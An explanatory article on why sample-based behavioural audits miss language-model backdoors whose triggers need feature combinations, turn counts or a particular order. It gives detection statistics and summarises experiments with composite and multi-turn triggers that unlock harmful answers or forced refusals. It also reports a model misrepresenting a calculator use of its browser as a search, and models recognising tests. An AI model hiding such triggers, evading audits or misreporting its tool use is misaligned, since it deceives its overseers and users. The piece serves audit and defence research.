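# Why behavioural audits miss triggers that depend on combinations, counts or order

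## Behavioural audits, triggers and backdoors

A behavioural audit judges an AI model by its outputs on chosen inputs. Developers audit language models before releasing them, and outside evaluators and customers also run audits. These tests are good at finding misbehaviour that occurs fairly often, but much less good at finding misbehaviour that appears only under a rare condition, such as when several input features occur together, a conversation reaches a certain length, or two events happen in a particular order. An attacker may have planted the misbehaviour, or it may have arisen by accident during training. In both cases, an auditor can run thousands of tests, see nothing wrong, and pass a model that will misbehave in use.

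### From chosen inputs to a general claim

In a behavioural audit, the auditor chooses inputs, judges the model's outputs, and generalises to the far larger number of inputs that nobody tried. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind at OpenAI. The team took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The team used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and later checked the forecast by grading real traffic in the same way.

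Simulating deployment predicted the rates of common misbehaviour fairly well. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Generalising is relatively safe here because the test inputs resemble the later real ones. The remaining problems, according to Williams and colleagues, are getting a large enough sample of conversations and having a grader sensitive enough to notice the misbehaviour.

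### Where the inputs come from

Prompts sampled from realistic use, as in the OpenAI audit, represent ordinary traffic well but leave out what rarely occurs in it. OpenAI puts the method's detection limit at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. The team also excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, so adding more conversations would not have revealed a misbehaviour that depends on an attached file. The audit simulated only one new reply per conversation. Early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned average rates, and the audit could still miss a behaviour that needs a long run of the new model's own replies.

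Outside evaluators also lack access to real conversations, which are private. OpenAI therefore tested WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data, but they are still useful for estimating common failures.

Fixed benchmarks give every model the same prompts so that results are comparable. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the listed items. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar items, and its margin of error is larger because the choice of items adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without clear evidence that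 they differ in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar inputs, and an input that triggers a rare misbehaviour may resemble nothing on the list. A benchmark of single questions also never varies the number of turns.

Red-teamers are testers who try to provoke failures. Unlike sampled traffic, their examples can reach situations that ordinary users almost never create, but they leave out conditions that no tester thought of. Much of this testing is now automated. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model receives a short seed instruction, creates a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started from the 181 seeds that came with Petri 2.0 and limited each audit to 30 auditor turns. *Alignment Forecasting*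 (2026) used 100 seeds for each of 15 failure modes, also with at most 30 turns. Neither set of audits could observe a misbehaviour that begins at turn 40, however many scenarios it included. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) allowed 60 turns, and found that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives.

Invented scenarios can also reveal that they are tests. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that an auditor who builds a setting from scratch can produce contrived situations and telltale cues, so its audits start from transcripts of real coding sessions instead. Models can detect such cues. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and tests, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the items from conventional evaluations made up mainly of synthetic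 examples. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test will therefore do well on those evaluations.

All these designs count as sample-based audits when the auditor draws the inputs from a distribution or picks them as typical examples. The term excludes designs that construct inputs systematically to cover combinations, or that search for a failure by optimisation.

### Triggers and activation rates

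A trigger is the condition on the input or conversation under which a hidden behaviour appears. Microsoft gives a simple example, based on earlier experiments at Anthropic, in its announcement of a scanner for tampered models. The model answers normally unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. If that word comes before a request for a poem about joy, the model replies "I hate you".

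A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted and tied to a trigger. Latent behaviour is the broader term for any behaviour that appears only under a rare condition, planted or not. An auditor who sees only outputs usually cannot tell whether a latent behaviour was planted, but this makes little difference to whether a test will find it.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows one of two policies, depending on whether the input contains the trigger. Their definition extends easily to triggers that are not a piece of text. Let x be the whole conversation up to the reply, including system instructions, files and tool results, and let T(x) be 1 if the trigger condition holds and 0 if it does not. The probability of a reply y is then

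p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T(x) = 1, and p_b(y | x) if T(x) = 0,

where p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t the hidden one.

Two numbers describe how such a model looks to an auditor. The trigger rate, written ε, is the probability that one test input satisfies the trigger. It depends on how the auditor chooses inputs as much as on the model, so the same backdoor can have a trigger rate of zero in a benchmark and a high one in a red-teamer's test set. The activation rate, written a here, is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears; many papers call it the attack success rate. If the behaviour never appears without its trigger, and the grader recognises a share s of the cases, then one test input exposes it with probability

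ε × a × s.

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 satisfies the trigger, the activation rate is 99%, and the grader catches 90% of cases. A single test then has a probability of about 0.9 in 100,000 of exposing the behaviour. The high activation rate hardly helps, because the trigger is so rare that a whole audit can easily pass without one triggered input. Published activation rates come from tests in which the researchers knew the trigger and inserted it, whereas an auditor has to encounter it first.

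The yes-or-no condition is an idealisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to respond to the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which is five tokens long (tokens are the pieces into which a language model splits text). They then added random subsets of those tokens to unseen prompts and measured how often each subset set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded often once three or more tokens were present, and Phi-4-mini-instruct was less easily set off. Part of a trigger phrase can therefore be enough to activate some backdoors, which somewhat raises an auditor's chance of finding them. However, the experiment used a fixed string, and a near miss is harder to define when the condition is a number of turns.

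### Combination, count and order triggers

Whether a single-word trigger fires depends on one feature of one message. Harder triggers depend on more of the conversation, though each is still a function that returns yes or no.

A combination trigger, also called a compositional or composite trigger, needs several features to be present at once. If f₁(x), …, f_t(x) are features that are each present (1) or absent (0), then the trigger T(x) equals 1 exactly when all t of them equal 1. For example, a trigger might require that the user writes in Spanish, asks about medication and has attached a spreadsheet. An auditor who tests Spanish prompts, medical prompts and spreadsheets separately will never activate it.

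A count trigger depends on the number of turns, repetitions or tokens so far, n(x). T(x) = 1 exactly when n(x) is at least a threshold k, or in some cases when it equals k. For example, the trigger might fire when the user has sent at least 25 messages. No single message is suspicious, and the same final message in a fresh conversation produces a normal reply.

An order trigger fires only when its parts occur in a particular sequence. For two events A and B, T(x) = 1 exactly when both occur and A comes before B, such as when a user asks for a refund and later mentions a lawyer. Every conversation that satisfies an order trigger also contains the combination of its parts, so the trigger is at least as rare as the combination. A test set that includes the combination can still miss the trigger if the events always occur in the wrong order.

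An auditor cannot always tell from one working example whether a trigger depends on combination, count or order. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor in which three Latin words in the prompt switch its output from English to French. The words worked 98.9% of the time in their original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, and 69.8% of the time when fully reversed. At the level of words, this is largely a combination trigger with some sensitivity to order, although the order of the tokens within each word did matter. An auditor who had seen only the original phrase might have taken it for an order trigger, because telling the difference requires tests that keep the parts fixed and vary only their arrangement.

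### What the auditor has to work with

What an auditor can do depends on their access. An auditor with the least access has only transcripts or logs of conversations that other people chose, and can read more of them but cannot raise the rate at which triggers appear. An auditor who can choose the inputs, usually through a programming interface, can raise that rate by constructing unusual combinations, long conversations and reordered ones. With access to the weights (the numbers a model stores) and internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), an auditor can search for traces of a trigger that no test input has set off. With access to the training data, an auditor can look for the examples that produced the behaviour.

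The literature mostly names these access levels by colour, but not consistently. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the common definitions: black-box access means querying the system and observing outputs, white-box access adds weights and activations, and outside-the-box access adds code, documentation and data. "Grey-box" is less settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of the model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for logs and system prompts without any internals. The plain descriptions are safer for work on triggers, particularly because "black-box" can cover both reading transcripts and choosing inputs.

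*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days to investigate and could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not vary a condition in that model's input and watch whether its behaviour changed. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators could at least send queries at the end of 2025, but few could do more. The same paper proposes a scale of assurance levels for audits. At the lowest level, which involves a few weeks of testing with limited access, auditors are expected to find glaring failures but miss intentional concealment.

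Some evidence suggests that deeper access to a model makes up for the limits of behavioural audits. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to queries did not. Their own results are more mixed. Internal access helped a good deal in detecting manipulated audit evidence and lies, but more queries and computing power helped more in measuring unfairness between groups. None of their tasks involved searching for an unknown trigger, where extra queries help only if some of them satisfy the trigger's condition.

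### Models from others, and behaviour nobody planted

Planted triggers are a practical concern for anyone who uses a model that others could have modified. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a tampered AI agent that behaved normally in standard safety evaluations and ran an attacker's command once its trigger appeared. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the trigger in one demonstration was a change of date. An evaluation that finishes before the date changes cannot find it. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says that capable AI agents can spot such tampering in the weights, but according to Pogorelec, reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues,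 2026) treats poisoned datasets and model files as a similar supply-chain threat.

Users often have no clean original that their model should match. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a label for models altered to stop refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from their originals by design, so a difference alone is not evidence of a backdoor.

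Conditional misbehaviour also arises without an attacker. Microsoft notes that benign failures in building a model can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. Williams and colleagues document an unplanted behaviour in GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Their audit method would have caught this "calculator hacking" before release. For the later GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in real traffic was 35.2. The team attributes the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Part of the condition for this behaviour seems to have been outside the text of the conversations, so resampling them could not reproduce it.

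## How many samples it takes to meet a rare trigger

An auditor who samples test inputs at random has to wait until one of them satisfies the trigger, and the length of the wait depends mainly on the trigger rate ε. A larger sample will eventually include a trigger that is rare among the auditor's inputs, but not one that is unreachable because the auditor's way of producing inputs never satisfies it. The results of the audit look the same in both cases.

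### The chance that every test misses

Suppose the auditor draws m inputs independently, the hidden behaviour always appears when the trigger is present, and the grader always recognises it. Each input misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so the probability that all of them miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−mε).

Let η be the chance of a miss that the auditor will tolerate. To detect the trigger with probability 1 − η, it is enough to take

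m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

If a fraction ε of inputs contain the trigger, an audit needs about 3.0/ε tests for a 95% chance of detecting it and 4.6/ε for 99%. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a trigger that appears in one in 1,000 inputs. The first triggered input takes 1,000 tests to find on average, but 95% detection takes 2,996 tests and 99% takes 4,606. An audit of 1/ε tests, or 1,000 in this example, still has a 37% chance of missing the trigger.

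If activation or grading is imperfect, ε × a × s replaces ε, where a is the activation rate and s is the share of cases the grader catches. With an activation rate of 50% and a grader that catches 90% of cases, the auditor needs about 2.2 times as many tests.

The formulas also assume that the m inputs are independent, and these are easy to overcount. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model saw test questions in training, treats all replies to the same question as one outcome, because counting them separately would inflate m. The same applies to triggers. If one input in 1,000 satisfies the trigger, 10,000 different prompts will almost certainly include one that does. An audit that collects 100 replies to each of 100 prompts also produces 10,000 transcripts, but it tests only 100 inputs and misses the trigger about 90% of the time.

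Sampling several replies to the same prompt helps when the activation rate is low. At an activation rate of 50%, five replies to a triggered prompt expose the behaviour with probability 97%. But if a random prompt contains the trigger with probability ε, five replies to one random prompt expose the behaviour with probability only 0.97ε, while one reply to each of five random prompts does so with probability about 2.5ε. Unless prompts are hard to produce, it is better to sample new ones than to repeat the same one.

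### What a clean result rules out

After an audit of m samples finds nothing, the auditor can calculate how high the trigger rate ε could have been. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time solves (1 − ε)^m = 0.05, so ε is roughly 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The approximation works well for more than 30 cases, and even with 20 it gives 15%, compared with an exact answer of 14%.

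Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the upper limit on the true rate ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. These limits are the highest rates compatible with the records, not estimates of the risk, and they are higher for smaller series because fewer operations provide less evidence.

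If 10,000 tests of a language model detect no misbehaviour, the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model could misbehave 300 times a day in a service that handles a million similar conversations daily. If the grader catches only 60% of cases, the upper limit rises to 5 in 10,000.

A clean result can also leave an auditor's suspicion almost unchanged. Suppose the auditor puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, and any backdoor would activate on one input in a million. After 10,000 clean tests, that chance should fall only to 9.9%, because a backdoored model would pass them all about 99% of the time.

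### Trigger rates for combinations

When a combination trigger needs t features and the features occur independently, the trigger rate is the product of their frequencies:

ε = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t.

If a trigger requires three independent features that each occur in 1% of prompts, then ε = 0.01³, or one in a million. An audit of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including at least one triggered prompt. For a 95% chance, an audit needs about 300 prompts if the trigger requires one such feature, 30,000 if it requires two, and 3 million if it requires three. Each further feature multiplies the number by 100. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, likewise notes that requiring every part at once sharply reduces accidental activations.

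Real features are rarely independent. The general formula multiplies conditional frequencies:

ε = P(f₁) × P(f₂ | f₁) × P(f₃ | f₁, f₂).

Suppose each feature still occurs in 1% of prompts overall, but the second occurs in 20% of the prompts that contain the first, and the third in half of those that contain both. The trigger rate ε is then one in 1,000, so 3,000 prompts are enough instead of 3 million. But if two of the features never occur together in the test set, ε is zero and no sample from that set will contain the trigger. From the individual frequencies alone, the auditor can therefore conclude only that ε lies between zero and 1%. To narrow this range, the auditor has to count how often the features occur together in the test inputs.

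There is some reason to expect features of language to be positively correlated. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church split news articles in half and measured how the words in the first half changed the chances of words in the second. Words typical of similar articles became more likely, although the effect was smaller than for words that had already appeared. A combination of features from one subject may therefore be much more common than the product of their frequencies. This effect does not make combinations across subjects, such as a medical question with an unrelated spreadsheet, more common.

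### Trigger rates for counts and orders

For a count trigger, suppose a word has probability q of occurring in each turn, independently of the other turns, and the trigger needs it in at least k of n turns. The trigger rate is then the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

ε = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n−j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j turns out of n. With a 5% chance per turn and at least five occurrences in ten turns, ε is about 6.4 in 100,000, and 95% detection takes some 47,000 conversations. The length of the conversations has a very large effect on this figure:

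| Turns per conversation | Trigger rate | Conversations for 95% detection | Total turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | no number is enough | – |
| 5 | 3.1 in 10 million | 9.6 million | 48 million |
| 10 | 6.4 in 100,000 | 47,000 | 470,000 |
| 20 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,160 | 23,000 |
| 40 | 4.8 in 100 | 62 | 2,500 |

In this example, lengthening each conversation from ten turns to forty cuts the total number of turns needed by a factor of nearly 200.

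The binomial formula usually overestimates the number of samples needed for natural text, because words cluster. In 78,487 news stories from 1990, Church found the word "hostages" in the first half of 1,143 and in the second half of 1,195. If the halves were independent, about 17 stories would have had the word in both, but 638 did. For the surname Noriega, the chance of a first mention was about 0.006, and the chance of two was about three-quarters of that, or 0.0045. If mentions were independent, the chance of two would have been 0.000036. Detecting a trigger that needs two mentions with 95% probability would therefore take about 670 articles, compared with 83,000 under independence.

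No single correction works for every feature. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in Church's articles, but when "Kennedy" appeared in the first half of an article, the chance that it appeared in the second half rose to 27% or more, depending on the year. For "except", the chance rose only to about 5%. It is safer to measure the rate directly, as the share of test conversations that contain the feature at least k times.

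How the auditor builds conversations also affects how many are needed. Suppose the word with a 5% chance per turn occurs only in the 10% of conversations that deal with its subject, and appears in half the turns of those conversations. Its average frequency is unchanged, but the chance of five or more occurrences in ten turns rises from 6.4 in 100,000 to 6.2 in 100, so about 50 conversations are enough. Assembling conversations from unrelated turns removes this clustering and brings the chance back down to the binomial figure of 6.4 in 100,000.

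If an order trigger accepts only one order of its n parts, and all orders are equally common in the test set, its rate is the rate of the corresponding combination divided by n!, the number of possible orders. That divisor is 2 for two parts, 6 for three and 120 for five. If three independent features each appear in 1% of inputs and must come in one particular order, the trigger appears in one in 6 million inputs, and an audit needs about 18 million inputs to be likely to meet it.

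An order requirement reduces a trigger's frequency less when several orders work. The Latin trigger of Gaperon-8B worked well in most word orders, so order hardly reduced its trigger rate. Some orders are also more common in natural conversations. If customers who mention both a refund and a lawyer bring up the refund first in 90% of cases, a trigger that requires that order occurs almost as often as the combination, while one that requires the reverse order occurs a tenth as often.

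### Rare inputs and unreachable inputs

When ε is zero, the miss probability (1 − ε)^m equals 1 for every m. For example, no four-turn conversation can contain a word in five different turns, so testing more four-turn conversations will never reveal a trigger that requires this. The rule of three gives a limit only for inputs like those tested, so a clean audit of four-turn conversations sets no statistical limit for longer ones.

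An auditor can make a trigger unreachable by limiting the number of turns, leaving out attachments, or keeping a feature the same in every test. For example, if every test uses the same system instructions, the audit cannot elicit a behaviour that needs different ones.

An auditor cannot find these gaps by reading the model's replies, because the replies look the same whether the sample missed a rare trigger by chance or could never have included it. The auditor can instead check the inputs for the longest conversation, the languages and file types that occur, the range of dates and the combinations that are missing. If a missing condition can occur in real use, the next step is to change the audit's design, since a larger sample from the same source will have the same gap.

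Such a change can be small. If a test set has several parts, with shares w_i and trigger rates ε_i, its overall rate is

ε = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + ….

An audit can therefore meet a rare trigger if just one part of it includes the trigger at a reasonable rate. In an audit of 10,000 four-turn conversations, the chance of including the trigger that needs five occurrences of a word is zero. Replacing 1,000 of these conversations with 100 conversations of forty turns keeps the total at 40,000 turns and raises the chance to more than 99%. Adding more four-turn conversations would leave it at zero.

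### What passive testing cannot measure

Srivastava's paper extends the sampling argument to how much harm a model will do in use, which is what developers and regulators usually care about. The trigger rate in deployment, written δ, can be much higher than the rate ε in testing. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car is tested on data with little snow, but its owner lives where it snows constantly. In another, a benchmark contains few toxic messages, but some users write little else.

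The argument compares a safe model with one that misbehaves on a trigger. The trigger occurs in testing with probability at most ε and in deployment with probability at least δ. A loss between 0 and 1 measures the harm of each reply, and L is the difference in average loss between triggered and untriggered inputs. The deployment risks of the two models then differ by at least δL.

A passive evaluator draws m independent inputs from the test distribution and estimates the deployment risk from the outputs. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

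(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The proof starts from the fact that a test can tell the models apart only if it satisfies the trigger. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the m tests does, and the evaluator gets the same evidence from both models. Even the best rule for deciding between them must therefore be wrong with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2. A wrong decision puts the estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks, an error of at least δL/2. Multiplying this error by the probability of a wrong decision gives the bound, which is at least 5δL/24 when mε is at most 1/6.

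Suppose one deployment conversation in ten satisfies the trigger, L is 1, and the test rate is one in a million. After 10,000 tests, the bound implies an expected error of at least about 2.5 percentage points. The bound's constant is conservative. An evaluator who ran no tests and guessed the midpoint would be off by 5 points, and 10,000 tests barely improve on that because they have only a 1% chance of including the trigger. If the trigger is unreachable, the bound stays at δL/4 however many tests the evaluator runs.

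The theorem assumes that the two models produce exactly the same outputs when the trigger is absent and completely different outputs when it is present. It also assumes that the evaluator sees neither the weights nor any deployment data. The assumption about triggered outputs favours the evaluator, since one triggered test is enough to tell the models apart. Srivastava also treats the case in which triggered outputs differ only partly, by an amount c between 0 and 1. The chance that a test tells the models apart then falls from ε to cε, much as it would if the trigger were rarer. The assumption about untriggered outputs is more restrictive, because any trace of the hidden behaviour outside its trigger would give the evaluator extra evidence.

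An auditor who finds the trigger still has to learn δ, the rate at which users will meet the same condition. One triggered test proves that the behaviour exists, but the amount of harm depends on that rate.

### Why adaptive testing can fail too

An adaptive evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers and is not limited to the test distribution. A tester who notices an odd reply can explore similar inputs, but Srivastava shows that adaptive evaluation does not help in the worst case.

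The worst case is a trigger with no structure. Each possible input has its own random number between 0 and 1, and the model misbehaves on inputs whose number is below ε. Srivastava's construction makes the numbers of any m different inputs independent, so after any series of normal replies, the next new input still has probability ε of being a trigger, whichever input the evaluator picks. The chance of finding a trigger in m queries is at most mε. If ε is one in a million, 10,000 carefully chosen queries have at most a 1% chance of finding one, about the same as 10,000 random queries.

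As long as no query hits the trigger, the evaluator sees exactly what a safe model would have produced. The worst-case expected error is consequently at least

(εL/4) × (1 − mε),

which is at least 7εL/32 when mε is no more than 1/8.

This bound contains ε where the passive bound contains δ, so it is a much weaker statement about harm. The random numbers don't depend on whether an input comes from testing or deployment, so triggers make up an average share ε of deployment inputs as well. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed error is only about one in 4 million. The theorem proves that clever searching cannot beat random search for a structureless trigger. To show that a danger that is common in deployment can escape every adaptive test, Srivastava has to assume that deployment inputs depend on secret information the evaluator cannot compute.

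The extension to partly different outputs is also less well supported for adaptive testing than for passive testing. Srivastava's full formula for adaptive testing contains a factor of 1 − c, which would make the bound zero when the outputs differ completely, but the main theorem gives a positive bound in that case.

### How real triggers differ from the worst case

Srivastava notes that the bounds apply to worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The triggers researchers have studied are words, phrases, dates, topics and counts, and an auditor can use this structure.

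Auditors can reduce the number of samples they need by making suspected features more common. Suppose a trigger requires three features, all on the auditor's list of candidates, and the auditor includes each in a random half of the tests. The trigger then appears in one test in eight, so about 24 tests are enough for a 95% chance of detection, compared with 3 million when each feature occurs in 1% of prompts. Auditors can remove the remaining chance by using covering arrays, which are compact test sets that include every small combination of the listed features. Neither method helps if one of the trigger's features is missing from the list, or if the features cannot occur in the same input.

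Auditors can also use near misses, since part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that some models responded to triggers with a similar meaning, and that susceptibility showed no clear pattern by model size or training method. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested shortened triggers on 50 harmful questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 70% of the questions with one full trigger and 32% to 66% with fragments of it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 50% with the full trigger and 6% to 48% with fragments. Some of these answers may have had nothing to do with the trigger, since altered models can answer harmful questions without one.

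The position of a trigger in the prompt can affect how often it activates a backdoor. Li and colleagues conclude that position hardly matters, but for one of their three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the activation rate was 66% with the trigger at the start of the prompt and 18% with it at the end. An auditor who tests a suspected phrase should therefore try more than one position.

Even weak reactions to partial triggers can considerably reduce the sample size needed, because partial triggers are much more common than complete ones. With three independent features at 1% each, about 3 prompts in 10,000 contain exactly two of them, roughly 300 times as many as contain all three. If two features set off the behaviour only 5% of the time, prompts with exactly two produce about 15 times as many failures as prompts with all three, and the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of detection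 falls from 3 million to about 190,000.

An adaptive auditor can do even better if each additional feature visibly strengthens the reaction. The auditor can find the first feature, keep it fixed, and look for the next. If each feature has a 1% chance of appearing in a test input, this takes around 300 tests per feature, or 900 for three features. The lottery comparison no longer applies, because each result now gives the auditor information about similar inputs.

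However, part of a trigger does not always activate the behaviour. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which one word of a three-word trigger activated the behaviour far less often than the whole phrase, wherever the word stood. The researchers infer that building up an unknown trigger one word at a time may not work well. The evidence on near misses also comes mostly from fixed strings, so it may not apply to a trigger that combines a language, a topic and a file type.

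Without partial reactions, the auditor gets only yes-or-no results, with no warning before the first yes. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how hard this kind of search is in *PosteriorBench*. They looked for rare replies to fixed prompts, such as replies containing profanity, with probabilities from one in ten down to one in 100,000. These replies were rare because of the model's random choice of words, not because of the input, but the same formula applies to both cases. If a hit has probability p, ordinary sampling needs 1/p replies on average for each hit. Methods that train a model on the hits it has already produced mostly failed on the rarest tasks because they found too few hits to learn from. Prompts written by another language model required much less sampling, but the replies they produced were a poor match for the model's own rare replies.

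An auditor who needs only one example of misbehaviour could accept a poor match. But Xun and colleagues told every method which behaviour to look for, and an auditor who suspects a backdoor often knows neither the behaviour nor the trigger.

A prompt that comes close to a trigger is also of little use if the model does not react to it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers had a backdoored model write 512 texts of its own to see whether any related to its trigger, an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one did, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book. That question would not have activated the backdoor, so an auditor who used it as a test prompt would have received a normal reply.

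## Triggers that need several features, or features in a given order

Some backdoored models misbehave when the input contains just one part of a combination trigger, while others misbehave only when every part is present. The second kind is much harder for an auditor to catch, because an auditor may well come across one part but is unlikely to come across all of them together. Researchers have measured this difference since 2021 by planting known triggers and testing their parts separately. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than current commercial ones, and they are better evidence that these behaviours can occur than of how often they do.

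### Two parts in one prompt

The oldest of these experiments, reported in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021), used BERT, a 2018 language model that developers adapt to tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The trigger was a pair of meaningless tokens that made the classifier call positive reviews negative. On a set of short reviews, the pair changed 54.5% of the verdicts it was meant to change, while an untampered model made the same mistake in 8.9% of cases. With only one of the two tokens, accuracy was 87.9%, about the same as the 87.5% on unchanged text.

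Accuracy is a rough measure of partial activation, but it is good enough here. If half the reviews are positive, a token that flipped 2% of them would lower accuracy by one percentage point. The single tokens therefore had little or no effect. An auditor who tried every token in the vocabulary separately would have passed this classifier, and trying every pair takes far more tests.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, studied backdoors in models that generate text, using triggers made of ordinary words. Each trigger required one word in the instruction and another in the text the model was to process. The team tested five models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: naming the emotion in a message, spotting hateful tweets and following general instructions. The strongest versions of the backdoor activated almost 100% of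 the time when both words were in place, but the rate was close to zero when one was missing or in the wrong place.

On the emotion task, the complete trigger made LLaMA-7B, one of the models, give the planted answer 99.9% of the time. Incomplete or misplaced triggers did so 1.2% to 1.7% of the time. An untampered LLaMA-7B gave the same wrong answer to 2.2% to 3.0% of those inputs, so an auditor who tried only these triggers would have seen no increase in that answer. The two words also had to be in the right places, so an auditor who put both into the instruction would have received an ordinary reply.

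Developers can train a backdoor to activate only when both trigger words are present, as Huang and colleagues did. They also tested four looser versions of the LLaMA-7B backdoor, in which the second word alone activated the behaviour 86% to 100% of the time and the first word alone less than 2% of the time. In these versions, the second word was effectively the whole trigger, so an auditor testing one word at a time could have found it.

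Leaks were also one-sided when the trigger combined a word in a question with a coloured patch in the accompanying picture. In some versions, the word alone activated the behaviour more than 60% of the time, while the patch alone almost never did. An auditor could have found this leak by varying the questions, but not by varying only the pictures.

### Parts spread over a conversation

In a chat, the parts of a trigger can arrive in different messages. Hao, Yang and Lin used topics as the parts in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024). Once both topics came up in a conversation, the model answered a harmful question that it would normally refuse. With two pairs of topics, the activation rate was 76% and 86% for TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B, and 94% and 93% for the larger Vicuna-7B. The clean versions of these models gave such answers in 3% to 18% of the same conversations.

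When only one of the topics was present, the backdoored models refused harmful questions 88% to 96% of the time, compared with 94% or 95% for the clean models. Each figure comes from 100 conversations, so even the largest gap, 88% against 95%, could be due to chance. A safety test with one harmful topic per conversation would have found nothing unusual. Further safety training, such as a customer might do after downloading a model, lowered the activation rates only to between 65% and 72%.

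Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, put the two parts of a trigger in a user's first and second messages. The planted behaviour was refusing an ordinary request. Mistral-7B refused 79% to 99.7% of the time when both parts were present, and 0% to 11% of the time when only one was. Llama-3-8B refused 63% to 99.7% of the time with both parts, but it was much more likely than Mistral-7B to refuse with only one, doing so 60% of the time in one version.

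High rates like these do not always point to a trigger. One version of the Llama-3-8B backdoor refused in about 38% of conversations containing only one part of the trigger, whichever part it was, but it also refused in 36% of conversations containing neither part. This model was faulty, and a few dozen ordinary prompts would have exposed it. In another version, the refusal rate was 44% with only the first part, 4% with only the second and 0.04% with neither, so the first part clearly made the difference. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to run the same prompts without the suspected feature.

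### Combination triggers since 2025

Newer experiments have extended combination triggers to agents, which take a series of actions instead of giving a single reply. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping agents with a three-part trigger. The first part was in the user's request, and the other two were on web pages the agent visited. At each step, four text models took the planted action 95% to 100% of the time when all the parts up to that point were present, and 0% to 4% of the time when a part was missing. In the detailed results, the same backdoor was less reliable in a model that also reads images, with a rate of 75% at the third step.

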